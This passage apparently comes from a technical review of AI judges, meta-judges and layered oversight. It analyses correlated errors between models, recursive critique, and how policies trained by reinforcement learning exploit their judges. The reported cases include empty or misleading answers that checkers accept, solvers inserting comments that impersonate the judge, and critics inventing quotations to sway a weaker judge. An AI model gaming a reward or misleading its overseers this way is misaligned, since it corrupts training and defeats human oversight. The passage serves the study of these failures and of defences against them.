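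Now suppose that the worse answer is longer and that the meta-judge shares the judge's bias toward longer answers. It favors verdicts for the longer answer, which are wrong, so the two rates swap, and it keeps 40% of the correct verdicts and 80% of the wrong ones. The filtered vote is now right only if p is above 0.8/1.2, or two thirds. If p is 0.6, the plain vote is right, but out of 100 verdicts the filter keeps 24 correct ones and 32 wrong ones, so the filtered vote is wrong.

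The bar depends only on the ratio of a to b, as the same condition shows when written in odds:

odds after filtering = p/(1 − p) × a/b

A meta-judge that keeps 40% of correct verdicts and 20% of wrong ones improves the accuracy of the remaining verdicts as much as one that keeps 80% and 40%, because both keep correct verdicts at twice the rate of wrong ones. But the first needs twice as many samples to leave the same number of verdicts. A meta-judge that keeps correct and wrong verdicts at the same rate discards data without improving accuracy.

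The condition assumes a very large number of samples, and smaller votes are less certain. With p at 0.4, 32 independent samples and ties settled by a coin toss, the plain vote would be right about 13% of the time. A filter that keeps 80% of correct verdicts and 40% of wrong ones would raise that to about 73%. DeepSeek's filter also differs from the simple case because it sums scores, so a few wrong verdicts with wide margins can outweigh a larger number of correct ones.

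### Items that no filter can rescue

The less often the judge is right, the better the meta-judge has to be at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones. For most of the kept verdicts to be correct, it must keep correct verdicts more than 4 times as often as wrong ones at p = 0.2, and more than 19 times as often at p = 0.05. At p = 0, no filter can produce the right result because there are no correct verdicts to keep. A very low p is nearly as bad in practice, since at p = 0.01 a set of 32 samples contains at least one correct verdict only a little more than a quarter of the time.

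A meta-judge that rejected every verdict on such an item would still give a useful warning, and if there were only two answers, the rejections would also imply the right choice. But the developer would be relying on the meta-judge's own opinion of the answers, and the judge's samples would have contributed nothing.

A judge's average accuracy doesn't show how many items it consistently gets wrong. Suppose two judges both average 80%, but one is right in 80% of its samples on every item, while the other is always right on 80% of items and always wrong on the rest. Voting over many samples brings the first judge close to 100%. It leaves the second at 80%, and no filter can raise that, because every sample on the remaining items is wrong. Agreement between samples doesn't identify those items either, since the samples are unanimous whether the judge is always right or always wrong. To find them,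 a developer has to compare the verdicts with correct labels.

Averages can also make a harmful meta-judge look useful. Suppose a judge has p = 0.9 on 90 of 100 items, and a bias lowers p to 0.6 on the other 10. The meta-judge keeps 80% of correct verdicts and 40% of wrong ones on the 90 ordinary items, but it shares the bias, so on the other 10 these rates are reversed. Over the whole set, it keeps 77% of correct verdicts and 52% of wrong ones. Filtering therefore raises the share of verdicts that are correct from 87% to 91%. This share is precision, the measure Li and colleagues used for their panels. But with many samples per item, the plain vote would be right on all 100 items, while the filtered vote would be right only on the 90 ordinary ones.

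### Where the error stops falling

A developer can pass the surviving verdicts to another meta-judge, which multiplies the odds by its own ratio of a to b, measured on the verdicts that reach it. If its mistakes are independent of those made by the models below it and it also keeps 80% of correct verdicts and 40% of wrong ones, the bar falls from one third to one fifth. A further independent layer lowers it to one ninth. An exact copy of the first meta-judge would approve everything it received, so its ratio would be 1 and the bar would not move. A model with the same bias but some randomness in its decisions would discard more of the remaining correct verdicts than wrong ones.

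The miss-rate formula for repeated critiques of a proof also applies to a stack of checkers, with layers in place of samples. Suppose a judge accepts 10 bad answers, 3 of which have a fault that every model in the stack overlooks, and each new layer catches half of the others that remain. The number still accepted falls to 6.5, then 4.75, then about 3.9, but never below 3. A new layer lowers that minimum only if it can detect a fault that all the existing layers miss.

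A vote or a selecting meta-judge returns one of its members' answers, so its error rate cannot fall below the share of questions on which every member is wrong. Chen (2026) calls this share β in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, so the system's accuracy is at most 1 − β. A meta-judge that writes its own verdict is not bound by this limit, although it may still repeat the members' mistake.

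Developers usually measure how strongly the errors of each pair of models correlate, but Chen proves that with three or more models these correlations do not determine β. A small example shows why. Two panels of three judges each grade four items:

| Item | Judges wrong in panel 1 | Judges wrong in panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | none |

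In both panels, each judge is wrong on two items and each pair is wrong together on one, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet all three judges in panel 1 are wrong on item 1, so no way of choosing among their verdicts can get it right, while panel 2 has at least one correct judge on every item. A majority vote is right on three items in panel 1 but only one in panel 2. To get every item in panel 2 right, a meta-judge would have to recognise a correct judge when the other two disagree with it.

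In Chen's largest test, 67 models from 21 providers answered 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 were wrong on the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and errors in the answer key could account for some of the 17.

Choosing the right model for each question was also difficult. On an easier mix of questions, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and a perfect choice for each question would have scored 96.7%. GPT-5-mini, given each question and a summary of the models' strengths, chose the best overall model every time, so it gained nothing over using that model alone. A meta-judge has more information because it reads a critique as well as the question.

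Hossain and colleagues found another case in which correlation misleads. They simulated a failure that affected only the judges with a strong preference for one answer position. As they raised the share of affected items to 20%, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07. By their formula, the panel of ten seemed to provide 6.0 independent votes instead of 3.4, but its majority decisions became less reliable.

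### How often models make the same mistakes

Two models can both get a question wrong and, if it has several wrong options, can also choose the same one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. They used existing multiple-choice results for 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and for 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer on average 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% on HELM. Choosing wrong answers at random would have produced matches 13% and 33% of the time.

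Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, but only by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 on HELM. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and other shared features. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the more accurate models again agreed more.

A measure that counts only questions on which both models fail does not give the chance that a second model will miss the first one's mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that also includes cases where only one model fails. Among pairs of responses with at least one wrong, it counts those in which both give the same wrong answer.

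Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, instead measured agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, and expected agreement is what that probability would be for equally accurate models that answer independently. Two models that are each right on 80% of two-option questions would agree 68% of the time by chance. If they agree 84% of the time, their similarity is 0.5.

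Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity between models rose with accuracy on both test sets. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains much of the trend.

A second experiment connects this similarity to false acceptance. Nine judges marked other models' free-text answers to 8,707 academic questions without an answer key. After controlling for the answering model's accuracy, the researchers found that every judge gave higher marks to models whose multiple-choice answers resembled its own, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. The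 result is a correlation, because nobody has a way to make a judge less similar to a model without changing the judge's abilities.

Kim and colleagues show how such marks arise when a judge grades against its own answers. It accepts a wrong answer that matches its own mistake and rejects a correct answer to a question it gets wrong. As a result, judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

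Later measurements on panels of judges make the loss easier to interpret. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is roughly

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

However many judges a developer adds, the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judges. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had a correlation of 0.39 when deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which gives 2.2 effective votes and a ceiling of about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies.

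The correct label in that test was the majority choice of 100 people, so some shared "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel had only 2.7 effective votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors. People share errors too, and by the same formula, ten human labels carried as much information as four to six independent ones.

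The figure is higher in forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3 among people. That human range comes from earlier research, and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how correlated judges' errors are.

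### What a correlated second opinion is worth

The most recent judges tested are also the most correlated. On 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy, with an error correlation of 0.56. Between the most capable commercial models and a group of small open models, which averaged 66%, the correlation was only 0.07. Hossain and colleagues' figures make it possible to estimate what each kind of model would add as a second judge. If two judges have error rates e₁ and e₂, then

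both wrong = e₁·e₂ + ρ·√(e₁(1 − e₁)·e₂(1 − e₂))

Suppose the first judge is 92% accurate and the developer keeps only the verdicts that the second judge agrees with. The last row adds a hypothetical model that is just as accurate but makes independent errors.

| Second judge | Accuracy | Error correlation | First judge's errors still accepted | Verdicts kept | Kept verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
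| Leading commercial model | 92% | 0.56 | 60% | 94% | 94.9% |
| Small open model | 66% | 0.07 | 45% | 65% | 94.5% |
| Independent model | 92% | 0 | 8% | 85% | 99.2% |

The commercial model approves 60% of the first judge's mistakes, although it is wrong on only 8% of all items. The small open model catches more of the mistakes but also rejects a third of the correct verdicts, so it keeps far fewer verdicts and they are no more accurate. Low correlation alone therefore doesn't make a model a good checker. These estimates describe average pairs of judges that vote separately, not a meta-judge that reads a critique.

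The results for whole panels are similarly mixed. Adding five open models to six commercial ones raised the number of effective votes on RewardBench from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. On a set of safety preferences, where the commercial models were less accurate, the eleven-model panel did best, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for those three. Both sets are small, so differences of two or three points are uncertain.

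### Do known biases reach the meta-judge?

*Judging with Many Minds* tested whether biases pass from judges to a model that reads their judgements. The researchers made one change at a time to 919 comparisons of two answers, drawn from two datasets. They swapped the answers' order, lengthened one answer, added a statement that most people preferred one of them, or told the model to reason through the task first. They then measured how often the verdict stayed the same. Every model in the system saw the change, so it could bias the meta-judge directly, just as it could the judges.

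In one arrangement, a judge gave a verdict and debated it with a critic whose prompt encouraged disagreement. For every pairing of models, verdicts became less consistent under a change of order after the first round. When DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself, its consistency on one dataset fell from 82% to about 72%, and two more rounds did not restore it. The researchers conclude that debate amplifies bias. But the measure cannot separate bias from instability, because a critic told to disagree could make verdicts change at random, which would lower consistency even if the judge favored neither position.

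In the other arrangement, a meta-judge read judgements from several models and either selected one or wrote its own verdict. Across all the set-ups, consistency was lower than for a single judge, typically by less than two points, and pools of only two judges did worst. The published results can also be compared by type of change. With all four models in the pool, each change has 12 results, one for each combination of three meta-judges, two ways of reaching a verdict and two datasets. The table counts how many of these results were more consistent than the same model judging alone.

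| Change to the prompt | Meta-judge more consistent |
|---|---|
| Order of the answers swapped | 9 of 12 |
| One answer lengthened | 6 of 12 |
| Reasoning requested first | 3 of 12 |
| Majority opinion stated | 3 of 12 |

Many of the differences are small, but the pattern fits the condition for a single item. Judges can differ in which position they favour and how strongly, so pooling their verdicts may partly cancel their errors. A statement about what most people prefer pushes every judge, and then the meta-judge, in the same direction. The experiment measured consistency, not correctness, so a system that always returned the same wrong verdict would have scored perfectly.

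### Making the errors differ

How many errors two models share depends on which models a developer chooses, and some pairs have complementary knowledge. Goel and colleagues found evidence of this in weak-to-strong training, where a larger model learns from a smaller one's labels. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model improved more when its answers had been less similar to the smaller one's. The relationship weakened but remained after they accounted for the gap in accuracy. The smaller model correctly answered some questions that the larger one got wrong even after training on correct answers. When trained on the smaller model's labels instead, the larger model answered 42% of these questions correctly, so it had gained something from the labels that it had not gained from correct answers. All the models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and the experiment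 tested training, not filtering.

The best evidence on checking comes from Lin and colleagues' work on proofs. Critiques from a different Google model led to better choices than the system's own verifier did, although the change of model may not explain the whole gain.

Differences in error between judges can go unused if the meta-judge can't identify the more reliable judge. *Judging with Many Minds* tested a model with an architecture altered to remove any preference for answer position. When this model acted as a critic in debate, GPT-4o-mini's consistency under a change of answer order was 83% on one dataset, compared with 79% alone and 65% after debating a copy of itself. When this model joined the pool of judges instead, consistency hardly changed. The pool contained more sound verdicts, but meta-judges that had to select one judgement were no more likely to choose this model's than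 another's.

Pairing a generative judge with a scalar reward model is another plausible way to get two judges that make different errors. DeepSeek's filter does this, but Liu and colleagues did not compare it with a generative filter of similar quality, so its gain may have come from something other than the difference in errors.

The evidence for tools and reference answers is stronger, since giving DeepSeek's judge the correct answer helped it far more on checkable tasks than any filter did. A program that runs tests can miss a fault that the tests don't cover, but the fluency or length of an answer doesn't affect its result. Someone has to supply the tests or the evidence, however. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a way to limit this work in fact-checking. It estimates when a panel's judges are likely to overlook the same false claim, and checks only those acceptances against outside evidence.

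## Training a policy against a judge and its meta-judge

The filters and panels described so far graded fixed sets of answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the answers and changes them in response to the reward. A judge and a meta-judge that pass few bad answers on a test set can pass many after training, because the policy has learned to write the kinds of bad answer they pass.

### Two layers form one reward

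Suppose an answer earns 1 if the judge accepts it and the meta-judge approves the judgement, and 0 otherwise:

reward = judge's acceptance × meta-judge's approval

Training uses only the product, so the two models act as a single reward function. Any answer that passes both becomes more likely, whether it is good or an *exploit*, meaning a bad answer that earns the reward.

Suppose each layer passes every good answer and 5% of bad ones, and 2% of attempts are good. Then 10,000 attempts contain 200 good answers and 9,800 bad ones. A single judge passes 490 of the bad ones, and these exploits make up 71% of the 690 accepted answers. Adding a meta-judge with independent errors reduces the exploits to about 25, or 11% of accepted answers. If the meta-judge makes exactly the same errors as the judge, it passes all 490 and the share stays at 71%. The table adds a harder task, on which only 0.1%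 of attempts are good.

| Good attempts | One judge | With an independent meta-judge | With a meta-judge that shares every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 71% | 11% | 71% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 71% | 98% |

An independent layer divides the number of exploits per good answer by 20. Good answers are 20 times rarer on the harder task, which almost exactly cancels the benefit of one layer.

These figures assume that both models have to approve an answer. A check like DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which can only dismiss faults the judge has reported, would make the policy's reward more lenient. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) identifies leniency as more dangerous than strictness. In its tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, the policy learned to exploit verifiers that erred towards passing answers, while verifiers that erred towards rejecting them only weakened the training signal.

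### What further training does to the shares

Suppose training makes every accepted answer more likely by the same factor until the policy writes only accepted answers. The shares in the table then apply to everything the policy writes. With one judge, a policy that starts with 2% good answers ends with 29%. The judge now accepts every answer, so the reward gives no sign that the other 71% are bad. With an independent meta-judge added, the same policy ends with 89% good answers.

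*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a task in which an answer is correct only if every replacement in it is correct, but the checker reads just the last two digits. A small model first learned from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits (wrong answers that the checker accepts) and 40% rejected answers. If correct answers and exploits had grown at the same rate, each would have ended up as half of the model's answers. Instead, after 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The checker rewarded both kinds equally, so the reward did nothing to keep the share of correct answers up. Exploits may also have been easier to write.

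The 5% in the example is an average over the bad answers that the policy writes at the start, and some kinds of bad answer pass far more often than others. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, measured which kind a policy exploits first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with several judges and 14 known kinds of empty or misleading answer. For each kind they calculated its *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded examples per training step:

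exposure = answers per step × share of answers of that kind × judge's false-acceptance rate for it

In all 12 main runs in which exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the kind with the highest exposure. The kind that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only 6 of those runs. The judge's overall accuracy did not predict which kinds the policy would exploit. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one.

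The formula extends to two layers if one multiplies by the share of accepted answers that the meta-judge also approves. Here are two invented kinds of exploit, with 256 answers per step as in Lyu and colleagues' runs:

| | Share of answers | Judge accepts | Meta-judge approves | Exposure, judge only | Exposure, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit A | 4% | 60% | 1% | 6.1 | 0.06 |
| Exploit B | 2% | 50% | 90% | 2.6 | 2.3 |

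The meta-judge removes nearly three quarters of the rewarded exploits but leaves B almost intact, so training will now reinforce B instead of A. This shift wouldn't show up on a fixed test, where the result would look like a success. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar shift when they used a rule to reject one kind of exploit. In the two runs where they blocked the kind the policy had exploited first, it exploited another kind instead, 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

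Their policy almost never produced these answers by itself, so they fine-tuned it to produce them. Runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation within 300 steps. A larger policy in a longer run might find other exploits that nobody has catalogued.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares the answers in a group of eight, and if the judge accepts a share q of the group, each accepted answer gets a weight, called its *advantage*, of

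√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

An exploit that is the only accepted answer of the eight gets an advantage of 2.5, compared with 0.9 if the judge accepts four. On hard problems, exploits make up a larger share of the accepted answers, as the earlier table shows, and each exploit also has more influence on the policy because fewer answers are accepted. A meta-judge that rejects most of a group also increases the influence of the remaining accepted answers, good or bad.

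### How far a judge's error rate can move

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (Wang, 2026) directly measures false acceptance before and during training. Wang trained small policies on school mathematics with judges that saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. Each judge's threshold was set so that it initially accepted 80% of correct solutions. The table gives results for the smaller policy, which has half a billion parameters and started at 33% accuracy on held-out problems.

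| Judge | False acceptance at the start | False acceptance, steps 101–150 | Held-out accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Even the best judge ended up passing almost three times as large a share of wrong answers as it did at the start. Two independent layers, each with that judge's initial pass rate for wrong answers, would together pass 2.6% of them. If both rates rose as this judge's did, the two layers would pass 22%.

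Testing a judge in advance still has some value, because across 12 combinations of judge and policy, judges that better separated right from wrong answers at the start tended to end up less deeply fooled. The judge may not be the only reason the smaller policy's accuracy stayed flat, since that policy showed no clear gain even when Wang rewarded it with the correct labels. The larger policy gained about five points that way. The paper has one named author and discloses that an AI agent ran the experiments and drafted the text, so a replication would be useful.

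The quality of a single judge can therefore matter as much as the number of layers. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a policy with a stronger judge, which agreed with their reference panel on 92% of items, compared with 76% to 82% for the weak one. On HealthBench, this policy scored 0.316 at the end of training and was still improving, while the weak-judge policy peaked at 0.293. Throughout training, the panel still rejected some of the items that the stronger judge newly credited. A developer could spend the same money on a better judge instead of a meta-judge, and a fair test of layering would include that option.

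### Whether exploits carry over to a second model

A meta-judge blocks an exploit only if the exploit doesn't fool it too. Wang tested this afterwards by giving a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge passed the Llama model about as often as ordinary wrong answers, or less. The exploits that had fooled the larger Qwen judges partly worked on the Llama model. However, the Llama model already accepted about half of ordinary wrong answers, so it would have been a poor second layer even against exploits that didn't transfer.

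Other exploits also work on judges that the policy did not train against. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a training run in which the policy collapsed into writing short openings with no reasoning after them, which a 72-billion-parameter judge kept rewarding. Several other judge models had the same weakness. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies learned to write adversarial answers while training against judges that reason before giving a verdict. Those answers also scored well with a separate "gold-standard" judge and on Arena-Hard, which the policies had not trained against. The training judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, which may be why they shared its weaknesses.

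These transfer tests probably understate the problem when the meta-judge is part of the reward. The policies had no incentive to fool the second model, but some of their exploits fooled it anyway. If both models determine the reward, training favours exploits that fool both.

The same results limit how well another language model can serve as the independent measure of success. *Rubric Dropout* describes a reasonable precaution, grading the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family and watching whether their scores diverge. If the scores don't diverge, the policy may be improving, or its exploits may fool both judges.

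### Critiques that learn to persuade

The meta-judge reads text that the judge wrote, which creates a second source of error. When the judge's reward depends on the meta-judge's approval, training favours any critique that the meta-judge approves. It should approve accurate critiques, but it might also approve critiques that sound confident or include invented details that are hard to check.

Models have learned to write reasons that persuade another model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic whose reward rose whenever a judge rejected a solution. In early runs, its critiques grew much longer and the judge rejected almost every solution, because it favoured longer critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words largely fixed this. Against a weaker judge, the critic learned to make up quotations from the solution or falsely claim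 that the solver had misread the question. Telling it to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because rejections still raised its reward.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives an example that is closer to meta-judging, because the judge graded written reasons. An automatic optimiser was rewriting another model's prompt to improve those grades. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser made every explanation open with a stock passage that was full of them and raised the score, though it contained nothing about the case. Wang and colleagues got similarly padded critiques when they rewarded a judge for matching human points, although their grader had a human critique to compare them with.

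A judge might learn to persuade its meta-judge in the same way, but this is still a conjecture. DeepSeek's judge earned higher ratings during training, but those ratings can't confirm or rule it out because they came from the judge's own meta-verifier. Persuasion would also have helped that judge less than it helps a debate critic, because the judge would have lost the reward for a badly wrong score, however convincing its critique was. A judge trained without expert scores wouldn't face that penalty.

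Training the judge this way could also weaken the meta-judge as a later check. Suppose the judge starts with ten common kinds of unsound critique, and the meta-judge rejects nine of them. Training suppresses those nine and leaves the tenth. If the same meta-judge then checks the judge while a policy trains, most of the unsound critiques it receives will be of the tenth kind, which it approves.

The policy might even influence the meta-judge through the judge's critique. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver with a judge and no critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge began to repeat the solver's steps. A meta-judge that read such a response might mistake the judge's restatement of the solver's argument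 for independent confirmation. Kenton and colleagues didn't use a meta-judge, so their runs don't show whether this would happen.

A meta-judge should be harder to persuade if it checks each claim against the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge verifies its objections instead of just summarising them. The debates were between fixed models, so the result may not hold during training. The form of the critique may matter too. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which trains an image judge on a meta-verifier's approval, compares written explanations with boxes drawn around the alleged fault. A box leaves less room for rhetoric, although it can still mark the wrong place.

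### Reward-model ensembles

Before anyone put a meta-judge into a reward, researchers tried to limit over-optimisation with ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models. Taking the lowest score is close to requiring approval from both a judge and a meta-judge, except that the members of an ensemble don't read each other's reasoning. An answer that fools every member still earns the full reward. Thomas Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles reduced over-optimisation, but Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* the same year that ensembles mitigate reward hacking without eliminating it.

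In more recent runs, an ensemble of copies of the same judge did little to help. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight votes from one judge for every answer, but averaging leaves the judge's bias in place, and the solver still exploited it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* lists an ensemble of different judges or prompts as future work.

### The nearest tests of a layered reward

No published study appears to have used reinforcement learning to train one policy against a judge and another against the same judge plus a meta-judge, then compared the two policies on an independent measure of quality. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) added a meta-judge to its travel-planning benchmark partly to reduce the risk of reward hacking, but checked it on 1,500 fixed conversations. The meta-judge lowered the score in 50 of them, and the researchers confirmed by hand that it had found errors the judge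 had missed. They report no similar inspection of the other 1,450, so the meta-judge's miss rate is unknown. Its effect on a policy in training is also unknown, because the paper did not test it there. *EnGRICH* did train policies and test them with a program, but it used its meta-judge to shape the judge beforehand, not as part of the policy's reward.

Two designs use a reliable check as the second layer. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, correcting the reward after auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers from 2.2% to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them gave 95.2%. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) explains one way to make partial audits count in full. A weak verifier gives reward a to the answers it passes, and a strong verifier audits each of these with probability p. If a caught exploit should be worth c, it receives

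a + (c − a)/p

With a = 1.2, c = 0.2 and p = 0.25, a caught exploit gets −2.8. The three in four exploits that escape the audit keep 1.2, so the average is 0.2, as intended. The calculation assumes that the strong verifier is reliable and that its errors don't depend on the policy. A language model used as a meta-judge could break that assumption, because the policy also learns to win the meta-judge's approval. An audit that establishes whether an answer is correct ties the reward to correctness, so the success of such audits is little evidence about whether adding another fallible judge would help.

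The closest test with fallible models is the debate experiment of Kenton and colleagues. Its critic was a second model meant to expose what the judge would miss, though it argued before the verdict and so was not a meta-judge. The policy, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The frozen judge was the weaker Flash Lite. If a share r of the judge's votes favoured the solution, the solver received r and the critic 1 − r. The experiment used an answer key to measure accuracy but not to calculate the reward.

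With the judge alone, reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Adding the critic raised peak accuracy to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed high for many more steps. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. This gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the lack of a later decline more important, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. But the runs with the critic used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training alone would delay exploitation of the judge, so a judge-only run at the same pace would show how much of the benefit came from the critic.

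Preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than runs with the judge alone, and some did worse. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the solver. This is a concern for meta-judges, most of which would stay fixed while the policy changes. The gains from updating MetaRM during a judge's training fit that conclusion, although they were small. A critic that keeps training can respond to new exploits, but it can also keep learning new ways to mislead the judge. In concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues describe, the solver's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

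Their set-up could also provide the missing comparison. Two policies would train at the same learning rate, one against the frozen judge alone and the other against the same judge plus a meta-judge that reads its verdict and critique. Further runs could use the meta-judge's compute for a stronger judge, or for a second judge that never sees the critique. Scoring all the runs against the answer key would show which kind of extra checking slows exploitation the most.

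## Third and higher levels of checking

A third model could check the meta-judge and a fourth could check the third, but the extra levels help most if judging gets easier at each level. If it does, someone who can't assess the policy's answers directly might still make the final judgement at the top level. Shao and colleagues claim that checking a named fault is easier than finding one, which covers a single step. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, hypothesise more broadly that criticising a critique is easier than criticising an answer, and that each further level is easier again.

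### People judging other people's work

In the experiments, one person answers a multiple-choice question and explains the choice. Another person reads two such answers and writes a critique, ending with their own choice of option. The writer of a *second-level critique* does the same after reading two critiques and the two answers, and the writer of a *third-level critique* does so after reading two second-level critiques and all the earlier critiques and answers below them. The 32 participants were graduates of similar ability, and each of the five tasks had 64 questions.

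A second-level critique requires five pieces of work: two answers, two critiques and the second-level critique itself. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with votes that also used five pieces, either five answers, or two answers and three critiques. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Answer | Critique | Second-level critique | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
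| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rises at each level on every task. Second-level critiques beat a vote of five answers by an average of 4.5 percentage points, but they beat a vote of three critiques by an average of only 1.6, and most of that smaller lead comes from mathematics. Critiques clearly helped, but on most tasks a developer could have collected a third critique and taken a vote instead of adding a level.

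People spent 1.7 to 7.6 fewer minutes on a second-level critique than on an answer, except in mathematics, where they spent almost a minute more. Their confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, rose on all five tasks.

Two of the tasks, English and mathematics, had a third level. Accuracy reached 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics, or four and two more questions correct than at the second level. The best votes using equal effort reached 63.3% and 91.2%. Third-level critiques took about 14 minutes on both tasks, slightly less than second-level ones, and confidence rose again.

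These results fit the hypothesis, but people at higher levels had more to read. Someone writing a third-level critique has seen six explanations by other people. The third-level critics did more than count opinions, since a simple vote of those six would have scored 60.2% in English and 87.5% in mathematics. But their better accuracy may come from the extra material, so it doesn't show that the judging itself became easier. Everyone was also judging people of similar ability, whereas the hypothesis matters most when the judge is weaker than whoever produced the answer.

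### People judging a stronger model

Wen and colleagues tested that situation with harder mathematics and English questions, on which two Qwen2.5 models (7 billion and 72 billion parameters) did better than the participants. The model wrote the answers and all the critiques except the last, which a person wrote. The table shows the percentage of times people chose the right option.

| Task and model | Person alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging second-level critiques |
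|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Average | 39.1 | 62.1 | 64.5 | 64.1 |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the model's answers. The next level of checking added 2.4 points on average. The level after that added nothing, and accuracy fell in three of the four settings.

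Part of the improvement also came from people copying a better model. A fairer measure of their judging is how much they outscored the texts they judged. The average margin was 5.3 points for answers, 5.3 for critiques and 2.2 for second-level critiques, and people did worse than the model in two of the twelve comparisons. If judging had become steadily easier, this margin should probably have grown. But differences of a few points could be chance in samples this small, and the paper gives no equal-effort vote for this experiment.

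People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy at the last level of checking. In English with the 72B model, their accuracy rose by almost eight points while their confidence fell slightly. With the 7B model, accuracy fell and confidence rose.

### Models judging models

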